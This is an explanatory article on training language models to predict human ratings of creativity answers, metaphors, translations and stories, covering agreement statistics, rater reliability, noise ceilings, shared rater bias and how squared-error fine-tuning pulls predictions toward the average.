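# Language models fine-tuned on human ratings as a proxy for human judgement

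## Why train a model to rate text as people do

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large body of text. Developers can train it further on texts that people have rated, so that it predicts the rating a person would give a new text. Psychologists use such models to score creativity tests, translation researchers use them to compare translation systems, and AI developers use them to train other models. The predicted rating is a proxy, which means it is measured in place of what we care about, the judgement of a human reader.

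A model that rates text as people do would be useful in creativity research, where a single study can produce thousands of answers for people to rate. In the alternate uses task, a widely used creativity test, people have two or three minutes to think of as many unusual uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, used answers from 81 psychology students about a shoe and a fork. The students' suggestions for the fork included painting with it and using it as a bridge for ants in an anthill. The students gave 1,265 valid answers, and ChatGPT-4o, given the same instructions in 81 separate chats, produced another 3,548. Two trained raters then scored all 4,813 answers for originality, from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (highly creative), based on how uncommon,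 remote and clever each answer was.

Larger collections take more work to rate. For *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (2025), five research groups pooled 49,391 answers from eight studies. Each answer had at least two raters, for a total of at least 98,782 judgements. Raters are often students, and they do not always agree on what is creative. Beaty, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* that people who score thousands of answers grow tired and rate less reliably. A teacher who wants to give the test to one class usually has no raters.

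### Word counts and semantic distance

Researchers have tried to automate the scoring since at least 1970, when Paulus and colleagues derived formulas that predicted scores on another creativity test, the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, from features such as the number of words and their average length (Forthmann and Doebler, *Fifty years later and still working*). Human raters tend to give longer answers higher marks, so a word count carries some information. But it doesn't measure what the words mean, so a long answer with an ordinary idea, such as a doorstop, will score higher than a brilliant idea in three words.

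Semantic distance, the method that came to replace word counts, takes account of meaning. A program goes through a large body of text and assigns each word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that words from similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. "Hammer" and "nail" end up close together, "hammer" and "tissue" further apart. The distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle θ between their vectors:

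distance = 1 − cos θ

Vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and vectors at right angles have a distance of 1. Domanti and colleagues give the example of the object "shovel" and the answer "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The angle between their vectors is 68 degrees, which has a cosine of .37, so the answer scores 1 − .37 = .63. The method is based on Mednick's 1962 associative theory, according to which creative thinking consists of connecting distant concepts.

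The method agrees only modestly with human raters on single answers. Researchers usually measure this agreement with Pearson's r, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they lie on a rising straight line. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* cites data from 12 languages in which r ranged from .23 for Hebrew to .52 for English. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the scores account for, which is about a quarter even for English.

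One reason to train a model on human ratings is that semantic distance measures only how remote an answer is from the object. An answer may be remote because it is ingenious or because it is nonsense. In an experiment described in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020), people gave common, creative or random responses on request. The random responses had the greatest distance, followed by the creative and then the common ones.

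Phrases cause a further problem because each vector represents a single word. *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, by Yu, Beaty and colleagues, gives the example of "breakdance platform" as an answer for a box. "Breakdance" is far from "box" and "platform" is much closer, so researchers must choose how to combine them. The paper's own rule keeps only the most distant word. Beaty and Johnson scored the same answers in two ways, by adding the word vectors and by multiplying them number by number. With addition, longer answers received lower distances (r = −.25), although human raters had given longer answers higher marks (r = .41). With multiplication, longer answers received higher distances (r = .47).

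Beaty and Johnson also report a correlation of .91 between semantic distance and human ratings across 171 people, who had each thought of uses for a box and a rope. The correlation is between two latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several noisy measures have in common. One was estimated from four raters and the other from five sets of word vectors. Pooling cancels much of the error in each measure. Between any one rater and any one set of vectors, on the same object, the correlations lay between .21 and .57. The higher figure is therefore compatible with the evidence above, because semantic distance can rank people fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer deserves a 2 or a 4.

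### Scoring models and prompted judges

Every rule for combining words is a person's guess about what raters respond to. The alternative is to train a model on answers and their ratings so that it learns how the two are related. *Semantic Scoring*, a page by the makers of a public tool for measuring semantic distance, now recommends such a model for most uses.

Developers build a scoring model in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from ordinary, unrated text. Some models learn to fill in words that the developers have hidden in a sentence, and others learn to predict the next word. Doing either well requires learning a good deal about grammar, meaning and what things are normally for. In fine-tuning, the developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples of one task. When those examples are texts paired with human ratings or preferences, the result is a scoring model.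 To build Ocsai, a scoring model for the alternate uses task, its developers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 27,217 rated answers. That is too few to teach a model English from scratch, but it can be enough to adjust a model that has already learned the language.

A prompted judge skips the second stage. The user describes the task to a general language model and asks for a rating. The German study did this with GPT-4 in late 2024, using a prompt that contained the object, the answer, an explanation that a creative idea should be both novel and effective, and an instruction to give a number from 10 to 50. The prompt included no rated examples. The two approaches differ in whether ratings for the task have changed the model's internal parameters. Both can involve a prompt, since Ocsai also receives its input inside a fixed one.

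A scoring model can fit the ratings it was trained on and still fail on other texts, so developers divide the rated texts before they start. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or which version to keep. They reserve the test data, also called held-out data, for measuring agreement at the end. If they used it earlier, their choices would be tuned to it and the result would overstate the model's agreement with human ratings. The page *Score with Ocsai* lists one version trained only on the training portion, so that others can reproduce the published results, and another trained on all available data. The second is probably better because it learned from more data, but no texts from that collection are left to test it.

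Held-out data can closely resemble the training data. If a laboratory sets aside a random tenth of its answers about bricks and ropes, the test answers are in-domain: they come from the same students and raters as the training answers. Answers about forks, written in Italian and rated by a different laboratory, are out-of-domain because they differ from the training data in prompt, language and rating standard. Some cases fall in between. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained one of their models for rating translations on judgements from 2017 and 2018 and tested it on judgements from 2019, which kept the general task but introduced newer translation systems.

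### Measuring agreement

Three statistics recur in this field, and they can give different verdicts on the same scores.

Pearson's r is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Suppose three answers have human ratings of 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 2, 3 and 4 give r = 1, although each is a point too high, because adding a constant to the scores or changing their scale doesn't change r. Predictions of 1, 3 and 2 give r = .5. Extreme values can distort r, and a single one added to otherwise noisy scores may bring it close to 1.

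Kendall's tau looks only at order. It goes through all pairs of texts, counts those that the model ranks as people do (concordant pairs, C) and those that it ranks the other way round (discordant pairs, D), and takes

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

when there are no ties. With human ratings of 1, 2 and 3 and predictions of 1, 3 and 2, two pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is 1/3.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, define it over pairs of translation systems. A pair is correct when the difference between the two systems' automatic scores has the same sign as the difference between their average human ratings. If people give three systems averages of 70, 75 and 80 and a model scores them .71, .78 and .76, the model orders two of the three pairs correctly, an accuracy of 67%. Without ties, accuracy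 equals (τ + 1)/2, so guessing yields a τ of about 0 and an accuracy of about 50%.

Ties complicate matters, and they are common. In one set of English-to-German translations, 53% of the pairs had equal human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, illustrate the problem with six translations and two imaginary metrics:

| | Scores of the six translations | Tau, leaving out tied pairs | Pairwise accuracy, counting ties |
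|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | .78 | .93 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | .60 |

Metric 1 gets one of 15 pairs wrong. Metric 2 gives different scores to four translations that the raters considered equal, so it gets all six pairs of them wrong, but its tau is still perfect. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend an accuracy measure that gives credit for correctly predicting ties.

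A correlation also depends on whether it compares scores of single texts or averages over many. It can be high across whole systems, or across people, even when the scores of single texts are rough.

### Measuring people, comparing systems, supplying a target

How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. Psychologists use Ocsai to measure people, and a person's score is normally an average over several answers. The students in the shoe and fork data gave about 16 answers each, enough for averaging to reduce independent errors to roughly a quarter of their size. Averaging does not remove errors that recur across a person's answers, so a model that overrates long answers will consistently overrate a student who tends to write them. A school that admits pupils above a cut-off needs the level of the scores to be right as well as their order, and a high r does not guarantee the right level.

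COMET, a family of scoring models for machine translation, takes a source sentence, a machine translation and usually a human reference translation, and predicts how people would judge the machine translation. Researchers mostly want to know which of two systems is better, so it does no harm if COMET scores both two points too high. A bias that favours one system does distort the comparison, and more data will not remove it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) explains why. Let F be the automatic score, and average the difference F(system 1) − F(system 2) over M sentences. The variance of that average falls in proportion to 1/M, so scoring many sentences soon makes it precise, but any difference in how F treats the two systems stays in the average at full size and can make a precise result wrong.

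One plausible source of such biases is that some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) based their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* on automatic metrics. They warned that it might favour such systems, and said that the official ranking would use human evaluation.

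The remaining use of a predicted rating is as a target, and keeping the best-scoring candidate is already an example. A scoring model used this way is called a reward model. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for stories, called StoryReward, from about 100,000 pairs of stories, one preferred and one rejected. Only about 6,000 of those pairs are based directly on how many readers each story had; language models wrote or labelled much of the rest. StoryReward scores several stories on the same premise, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to adjust the story generator so that its stories score better, as *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) does.

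This is the most demanding of the three uses because selection favors texts that the model overrates. Suppose a reward model rates one story in a hundred a point too high or too low. These errors hardly affect a comparison of averages. But a user who picks the top story out of hundreds is quite likely to pick one that the model overrates, and a generator in training can learn to produce more such stories.

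## The human ratings the model learns from

A scoring model learns to reproduce the ratings it is trained on, so it also learns the raters' habits and mistakes. Laboratories choose the raters, tell them what to look for, give them a scale and usually average their answers. These steps differ between laboratories, even when the laboratories give the resulting ratings the same name.

### Instructions and scales

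Much creativity research relies on the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative" (quoted in *A scattered CAT*, a review of the method by Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), without listing the features that make it so. In a typical study, people write a haiku or make a collage, and a panel of judges who know the field rates all the products.

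*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out rules for how judges rate a batch of products. The judges work alone, without training or set criteria. Each sees the products in a different random order and rates them relative to one another, because most participants' work would score very low beside the best in the field. A rating of 4 therefore means "good for this batch", and batches differ in quality.

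The alternate uses task needs different raters, since it is hard to say who would be an expert on uses for a brick. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, explain that research assistants usually rate the answers and that laboratories give them some training or guidelines, which makes their ratings more alike. In their data, three assistants rated 3,224 answers about a brick and a knife. The guidelines came from J. P. Guilford, a pioneer of creativity testing, who described creative ideas as uncommon (few people have them), remote (far from everyday ideas) and clever (showing insight or wit).

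Other raters follow different instructions. Those in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* generally looked for both novelty and effectiveness, though the definition varied slightly across the eight studies. Dumas, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, had five raters score children's answers for originality and told them to ignore whether an idea would work. A brick that hovers over the garden and waters it might get a 5 from those raters and a 2 from raters who also consider effectiveness.

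The same score can also mean different things in different datasets. Dumas and colleagues taught their raters to expect a bell-shaped distribution, with most answers at 2, 3 or 4, and the average rating was 2.99. The German ratings clustered in the lower and middle parts of the scale, so a 3 was an ordinary score for the children but a fairly good one in much of the German data. Developers who pool such datasets train a model on several targets that share a name.

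Raters of translations often mark errors instead of giving an overall impression. In a widely used scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a translator highlights each error, names its type and decides how serious it is. A common weighting is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors has 7 penalty points. A second person can check these labels. But all translations without errors get the same score, which produces the many ties mentioned earlier.

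A rater can also read two texts and choose the better one. The choice doesn't show how good either text is, since two dreadful stories produce the same kind of label as two excellent ones, but a strict rater and a lenient one may well prefer the same text. Some developers instead infer preferences from behaviour, such as the reader counts behind part of StoryReward's training data or the Reddit votes in LitBench, a collection of paired stories. Nobody asked those readers to compare two stories, and a story may attract more readers because of its title or the day it appeared.

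### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Ratings of the same texts vary for several reasons. Some texts get higher ratings from everyone (a variance of V_text), and some raters are more generous than others (V_rater). The rest of the variation is one person's reaction to one text, including slips (V_error). The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation that comes from the texts. For a single rater it has two main versions:

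consistency ICC = V_text / (V_text + V_error)

agreement ICC = V_text / (V_text + V_rater + V_error)

If one rater gives three texts 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is 1/3. The raters put the texts in the same order but are always two points apart.

The choice of reliability measure can change whether a dataset's ratings look reliable. In Dumas and colleagues' study, five raters scored 10,449 answers with a consistency of .844, which most researchers would call good. The ICC for exact agreement was .224, and all five gave the same rating to only 588 answers. Part of the gap between .844 and .224 may arise because .844 describes the average of five raters, and averages are more reliable than single ratings.

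The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of this gain. If r is the reliability of one rater (the consistency ICC above), the reliability R of an average over n raters is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = .5, two raters give a reliability of 1/1.5 = .67 and five give 2.5/3 = .83. The formula can also be solved for r, which helps when comparing studies that used different numbers of raters. In the German data, one study had a reliability of .786 with three raters and another had .813 with six. The second has a slightly higher reliability only because it used more raters, who agreed less with each other (r is about .42, compared with .55 in the first).

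Reliability limits how well any model can appear to do. Think of the average rating X as a true score T, which is the average that an endless supply of similar raters would give, plus an error unrelated to T. The best possible model would predict T exactly, and its correlation with X would be

corr(T, X) = V_T / √(V_T × V_X) = √(V_T / V_X) = √R

This is the noise ceiling. For r = .5 it rises with the number of raters as follows:

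| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .71 |
| 2 | .67 | .82 |
| 5 | .83 | .91 |
| 10 | .91 | .95 |

A second panel of the same size would fall below the ceiling because its average contains errors too. Two panels correlate at R, so with two raters per text, a perfect model could reach a correlation of .82, while a new pair of people would reach about .67. A model that agrees with a panel better than other people do may simply be less noisy.

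Fatigue also makes ratings noisier. Cseh and Jeffries calculate that each judge in one study apparently rated about 3,564 answers. They found no research on how many items a judge can compare at once, though Amabile's early results hint that judges agree less when the task takes longer. Silvia and colleagues tried having raters give one score to a person's whole sheet of answers. This took 1,356 ratings instead of 9,672, and the scores were still reliable. But they apparently carried less of the information the researchers wanted, since personality traits accounted for only 15.5% of the variation in them, compared with 48.3% for scores based on separate ratings of each person's two best answers.

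Laboratories can also divide the answers among a pool of raters. In two of the German studies, two of five people rated each answer. An answer's average rating then depends partly on whether it happened to be assigned to generous raters, and this chance variation becomes part of the label used to train the model.

### When raters agree for the wrong reasons

Hennessey and colleagues treat agreement among suitable judges as validity by definition, so a product is creative if the judges independently find it creative. This is coherent when one wants to know those judges' opinion. It is less helpful when the ratings stand in for something else, because the true score T includes everything the raters have in common, such as a bias toward long answers.

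A bias that raters share can make their ratings more reliable but less closely related to quality. Suppose the quality of the answers has a variance of 1 and each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. One rater's reliability is .5, and the average of five raters correlates .91 with quality. If all the raters also share a liking for length, with a variance of .5 and no relation to quality, one rater's reliability rises to 1.5/2.5 = .60, and the reliability of five rises from .83 to .88. The correlation of their average with quality falls from .91 to .77, and adding more such raters can't raise it above .82. A model trained on these ratings would learn the liking for length, which would improve its score on held-out ratings from the same people.

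Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 10 published poets and 106 students rate 205 short science-fiction poems on a scale from 1 to 6. The two panels disagreed. The students gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 to the poets' 3.09. Their pooled ratings were also more reliable (.935 against .832), but only because there were more students. Ten students would have reached only .575, and by the Spearman–Brown formula a single student's reliability would be about .12, against .33 for a single poet.

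The students' and poets' average ratings correlated at only .216. Noise explains little of the disagreement, since the standard correction, dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises the correlation only to about .24. A model could match the students' average almost perfectly and still give very little information about what the poets would think.

The gap between novices and experts isn't always so wide. Cseh and Jeffries report that novices and professional critics ranked films very similarly, although the critics gave lower marks. They also report that novices came closer to experts on short stories than on poems. Experts don't always agree with each other more than novices do, either. Dumas and colleagues cite a study in which design engineers agreed less about students' designs than non-experts did, perhaps because each engineer had built up different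 knowledge.

Panels of different kinds of experts can also judge the same work differently. Amabile had artists, art teachers and psychologists rate collages by 22 girls. Each group agreed well among themselves, with reliabilities from .73 to .88, but Kaufman and colleagues point out that the artists' ratings correlated only .44 with the psychologists'. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* (Anderson, Beghetto and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar split over decorated Easter eggs. Artists and craftspeople valued the look of an egg and the risk of working on something so small and fragile, while priests and ethnographers cared about tradition and mostly disliked departures from it. Adding raters from either group would measure that group's taste more precisely.

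What judges know about the maker can also affect their ratings. In an experiment that Hennessey and colleagues recount, undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. One group learned the artists' true ages, another received the ages reversed, and a third received no age information. Agreement was high within all three groups, but both groups with age information gave higher ratings than the group without it. No one could have detected this difference from the reliability figures. The rule about random orders guards against a related problem, since judges who all see the same sequence may agree partly because of it.

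All five raters in the study by Dumas and colleagues worked on the project that collected the answers. They differed in ethnicity and first language, but all were adults aged 21 to 37 judging what would surprise a child. One eight-year-old suggested cutting the brim off a hat so that it would look silly, and the ratings of that answer ranged from 1 to 4.

### Showing raters scored examples

Amabile's method does not allow training, but researchers who want novices to rate like experts sometimes show them examples. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which non-experts looked at 16 drawings with experts' ratings. On a second set of drawings, the average correlation between expert and non-expert ratings was .91.

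Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing examples affects people's ratings of design solutions in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* Undergraduates had earlier proposed solutions to practical problems, such as helping people with learning impairments to retain information, and at least three trained raters had scored each proposal. The researchers recruited new raters with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and kept 72 of them after checks. Before rating, 37 of them saw three example solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5, while the other 35 saw no examples. Everyone rated each solution for originality, explained the rating in a sentence or two, and then rated the solution for uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness.

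The examples barely affected accuracy. Ratings correlated with the earlier panel's scores at .44 without examples and .47 with examples. With examples, remoteness became a significantly weaker predictor of originality. Uncommonness also weakened and cleverness strengthened, but neither change was statistically significant. Raters without examples drew more comparisons in their explanations, and Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that they were searching their memories for other solutions, which made remoteness more salient. I would be tentative about this because the 72 people supplied 936 ratings, about 13 each, and the significance test treats ratings from the same person as independent.

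The same paper gave the task to two small prompted judges from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Examples did help them, raising their correlations with the earlier panel from .60 and .67 to .74 and .76. These correlations are higher than the human ones, but the noise in a single person's ratings is not averaged out. With examples, the models also hardly distinguished between uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness as possible reasons for the panel's scores. Their ratings of these three qualities moved closer to their originality ratings, with correlations of up to .99, while no two of the human ratings correlated above .67.

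### What averaging removes

Averaging ratings hides disagreement between raters. The model receives the same target, 3, for an answer that two raters both found middling as for one that they scored 1 and 5.

Researchers often want to average two raters' scores. If one rater gave a 5 by mistake, or gives everybody a 5, the average is a better estimate than either rating. Most answers to the alternate uses task are short and ordinary, and there is little reason to think that a one-point disagreement about an answer like "doorstop" reflects a deep difference in taste.

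Some disagreements, however, are about the idea. One child in the data of Dumas and colleagues wrote of a toothbrush, "When it is alive it can brush your own teeth". A rater could score this low because brushing teeth is the least original use of a toothbrush, or high because the toothbrush comes alive and does it by itself. An average of about 3 on the 1-to-5 scale would describe neither reading. Raters disagreed more about longer answers, less original ones and those from younger children, and a statistical model with these and other features accounted for 72% of the variation in disagreement. Disagreement can be predictable without being meaningful, though, since a long answer may just be harder to follow.

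*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* proposes sorting works by both the average and the spread of their ratings. Among the top tenth by average, for example, works with a standard deviation below 0.25 count as unambiguously creative and those above 1 as ambiguously creative. The works with the greatest spread usually have middling averages, so a researcher who looks only at the top-rated works will miss them. The method needs at least three raters, and with only three, one careless rating can make a work look controversial.

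Another approach is to model the raters themselves. Judge response theory, which Myszkowski and Storme proposed in 2019, treats each judge like a question in a test. It estimates the creativity of each work, how severe each judge is, and how well each judge separates stronger work from weaker. This can correct for a work happening to get two generous judges. But it places all works on one scale, so it cannot represent the artists and the priests as two groups that judge eggs by different standards.

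A scoring model can represent disagreement between raters if it has a separate output for each rater, or if it predicts what share of raters would choose each score. It could then predict a split for the living toothbrush and agreement on a 3 for a dull answer. Both methods require the individual ratings, and the first needs enough of them from each person to learn that person's taste. Laboratories that keep the individual ratings can still average them later, whereas a published average of 3 doesn't show whether the raters agreed or gave a 1 and a 5.

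## How fine-tuning turns ratings into a scoring model

Fine-tuning repeats one step thousands of times. The model predicts a rating for a text, and a program measures how far the prediction is from the human rating. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to bring its prediction for that text closer to the human rating.

### One rated answer

In *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models*, DiStefano, Patterson and Beaty pooled seven datasets in which people had described an unpleasant experience with a creative metaphor. One answer about a boring class was "my class was like a farmer's market: we were all vegetables". Two to four trained raters scored each metaphor from 1 to 5.

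DiStefano and colleagues converted each average rating to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its dataset's mean, and used that as the target. This puts strict and lenient panels on a common scale, but it also treats all seven datasets as equally good on average. Suppose the farmer's market metaphor was one standard deviation above its dataset's mean, so its target is 1.0.

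An answer makes little sense without the question, so the researchers put both into a fixed sentence that began "A creative metaphor for a boring class is". They also tried "novel", "useful", "surprising" and "unique" in place of "creative". "Surprising" worked best for one of their two models and "novel" for the other. But they varied the adjective together with three other settings, so these results may be partly due to chance.

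A program splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a vector. Each layer of the model then revises each vector based on other tokens in the sentence, so "vegetables" gets a different vector here than it would in a recipe. Scoring requires one vector for the whole text, so developers either average the token vectors or use the vector of a single token, such as the last. In RoBERTa and GPT-2, the two small models that DiStefano and colleagues fine-tuned, this vector has 768 numbers.

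An added output layer turns the vector h into a predicted rating ŷ. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

ŷ = w·h + b

The weights w start out random, so the first predictions are not useful. For a toy vector of two numbers, h = (2, 1), with weights w = (0.1, 0.2) and b = 0, the prediction is 0.4. The target is 1.0, so the error is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.36.

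The program now works out how fast the squared error would change as each weight, or b, increased. This rate is 2(ŷ − 1.0)h = (−2.4, −1.2) for the weights and −1.2 for b. The program multiplies each rate by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight or from b. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become (0.22, 0.26), b becomes 0.06, and the prediction rises to 0.76.

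The same calculation, carried back through the layers, gives an adjustment for every weight in the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning can therefore change both how the model represents a text and how the output layer converts that representation into a score.

Each update uses the average error over a small batch of answers. The best RoBERTa model used batches of four and a learning rate of 0.000004. It went through its roughly 2,700 training answers 111 times, for about 74,000 updates. DiStefano and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings for each model and kept the combination with the lowest squared error on the validation data.

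Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Developers can also train only the output layer. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) does this with an output layer that goes over all the token vectors several times, because a plain average can obscure a signal carried by a few words. It outperformed earlier methods on six datasets about sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality. The idea seems promising for metaphors, where the rating may depend on a single word, but none of the six datasets was about metaphors.

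### COMET's architecture

COMET, by Rei and colleagues, takes a source sentence (s), a machine translation (h) and a human reference (r). It passes each one separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a model pre-trained on many languages, which produces a vector for every token at every layer. COMET then takes a weighted average over the layers, with weights learned in training, and a plain average over the tokens, which leaves one vector per sentence.

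COMET then joins six vectors end to end:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The products and differences capture how the translation departs from the source and the reference, so the output layer doesn't have to learn how to compare them. With 768 numbers per sentence, x has 4,608. A small network reduces these to 2,304 numbers, then 1,152, and finally one, the predicted score. Rei and colleagues left out the source vector because it added almost nothing. In a test on 18 language pairs, including it helped in only eight, and it raised Kendall's tau for those eight by an average of .0009.

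During the first pass through the data, the researchers trained only the new network. Its weights were still random, so its early errors were a poor guide to how XLM-RoBERTa should change. They then trained the whole model, but set XLM-RoBERTa's learning rate to a third of the new network's to keep it from losing what it had learned in pre-training.

The first COMET models each learned from one kind of judgement. One used 12,000 translations of customer support messages, with the translation errors marked, and another used 173,000 translations with the amount of human editing needed to correct them. Later versions learn from two kinds in turn. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe training first on direct assessments, which are overall quality scores, and then on Multidimensional Quality Metrics scores, which are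 based on errors. On the same hardware, one pass through the first set took ten hours and one through the second took one hour.

In a study mainly about COMET's performance on biomedical text, Zouhar and colleagues also varied the length of each stage. On ordinary test data, a model with neither stage had a tau of .118. One pass through the error-based scores alone raised it to .285, one pass through the overall scores alone to .324, and one pass through each to .333. The best combination reached .337. Most of the gain came from the first stage, and further passes hardly helped.

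In the second stage, training on the raw error-based scores was "very unstable", so Zouhar and colleagues converted each annotator's scores to z-scores separately to adjust for differences between annotators.

Suppose one annotator's scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and another's average −8 with a standard deviation of 6. A score of −5 is poor from the first (z = −1.5) and better than average from the second (z = 0.5). COMET's input doesn't include who rated a translation, so training on raw scores would give it contradictory targets.

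Normalization removes a real difference in quality if one annotator received worse translations than another. In Zouhar and colleagues' biomedical data, the same annotator rated every system's translation of a given document, so normalization preserves differences between the systems.

### Why squared error leads to the average

Raters disagree about the same text, and a model trained on squared error settles on their average. To see why, let Y be the rating that a randomly chosen rater gives to a text x, and let m be the average of such ratings, E[Y | x]. For any prediction p, write Y − p as (Y − m) + (m − p) and square it. On average, the cross term 2(m − p)(Y − m) is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. This leaves

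E[(Y − p)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + (m − p)²

The first term on the right is the raters' disagreement, which no prediction can reduce. The second is zero when p = m and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is m, the average rating for the text.

If a text draws ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5, that prediction is 2, which nobody gave. Other measures of error favour other predictions:

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors | Exact matches |
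|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 48 | 12 | 1 |

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the best prediction is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most common value for exact matches. A developer who chooses squared error therefore accepts a score of 2 when three bored raters give a 1 and one delighted rater gives a 5.

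Training data rarely contain many ratings of one text, so in practice the model averages over similar texts. Answers with similar vectors get similar predictions. If an ingenious pun and a flat comparison have nearly identical vectors, the model will predict something between their ratings for both. Longer training can help the model distinguish them, but a model with millions of weights may do so by memorizing the individual ratings, including their noise. Its squared error then keeps falling on the training data but rises on the validation data.

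### Why predictions cluster in the middle

The ratings that a model predicts usually vary less than the ratings that people give. Suppose the predictions are well calibrated, which means that texts with a predicted rating of 4 have an average human rating of 4, and likewise for every other value. The human rating Y is then the prediction P plus an error that is uncorrelated with P, so the covariance of Y and P equals the variance of P. Putting this into the formula for Pearson's r gives

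r = Cov(Y, P) / (SD(Y) × SD(P)) = Var(P) / (SD(Y) × SD(P)) = SD(P) / SD(Y)

At r = .8, well-calibrated predictions have .8 of the standard deviation of the ratings.

Suppose the ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and that ratings and predictions are linearly related. On average, an answer's prediction is then only r², or .64, times as far from the mean as its rating. Answers that people rated 5 get an average prediction of 3 + .64 × 2 = 4.28, and answers they rated 1 get 1.72. The model is still well calibrated, since answers with a prediction of 4.28 have an average rating of 4.28. But its predictions are consistently too low for the answers that raters liked best.

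Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this. An answer that averages 5 from two raters probably got lucky with its raters, and a larger panel would give it a lower average. If the average ratings have a reliability of .8, even a model that predicted the true scores exactly would give these answers only 4.6 on average. The rest of the drop, from 4.6 to 4.28, comes from the model's own limitations.

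In the metaphor data, both models made larger errors on extreme answers. For answers within two standard deviations of the average rating, the mean prediction error was .68 for RoBERTa and .65 for GPT-2. For more extreme answers, it was 1.16 and .99. DiStefano and colleagues conclude that both models underrate highly creative metaphors and overrate weak ones. RoBERTa's predictions correlated at .72 with the ratings of held-out metaphors. A well-calibrated model with that correlation would on average miss an answer two standard deviations from the mean by 2 × (1 − .72²) = .96 standard deviations, so errors of roughly this size are expected.

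The compression doesn't affect Pearson's r, but it reduces the number of answers predicted to score above a high cut-off. With the mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1 used above, and bell-shaped distributions, about 67 answers in 1,000 would have human ratings above 4.5, but only about 30 would have predictions that high. Stretching the predictions until they vary as much as the ratings would restore the count but raise the average squared error from .36 to .40.

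### Quality, shared bias and noise

The same reasoning shows which of the raters' errors a model learns. Write the rating of text i by rater j as

Y_ij = Q_i + B_i + E_ij

Here Q_i is the quality we care about, B_i is the amount by which the raters as a group overrate or underrate the text, and E_ij is everything else, which averages to zero over raters. The model learns the average rating given the text:

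E[Y | x] = E[Q | x] + E[B | x]

The noise E has dropped out, but the shared bias B remains.

Suppose raters give long answers an extra half point, and each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1. For a long answer with a quality of 3, one rater's typical error (the root mean square) is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12. A perfectly trained model predicts 3.5 every time, an error of 0.5. It is more accurate than any one of its raters, but it overrates long answers as they do on average. Ten times as many ratings from the same raters would bring an imperfectly trained model closer to 3.5.

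A model can learn only rater biases that are related to the text it receives. If a rater grows harsher during the afternoon but the answers are in random order, the harshness acts as noise. A strict rater also adds only noise if the laboratory assigns answers to raters at random. But if that rater scored all the answers about bricks, the model will learn to give low ratings to uses for a brick.

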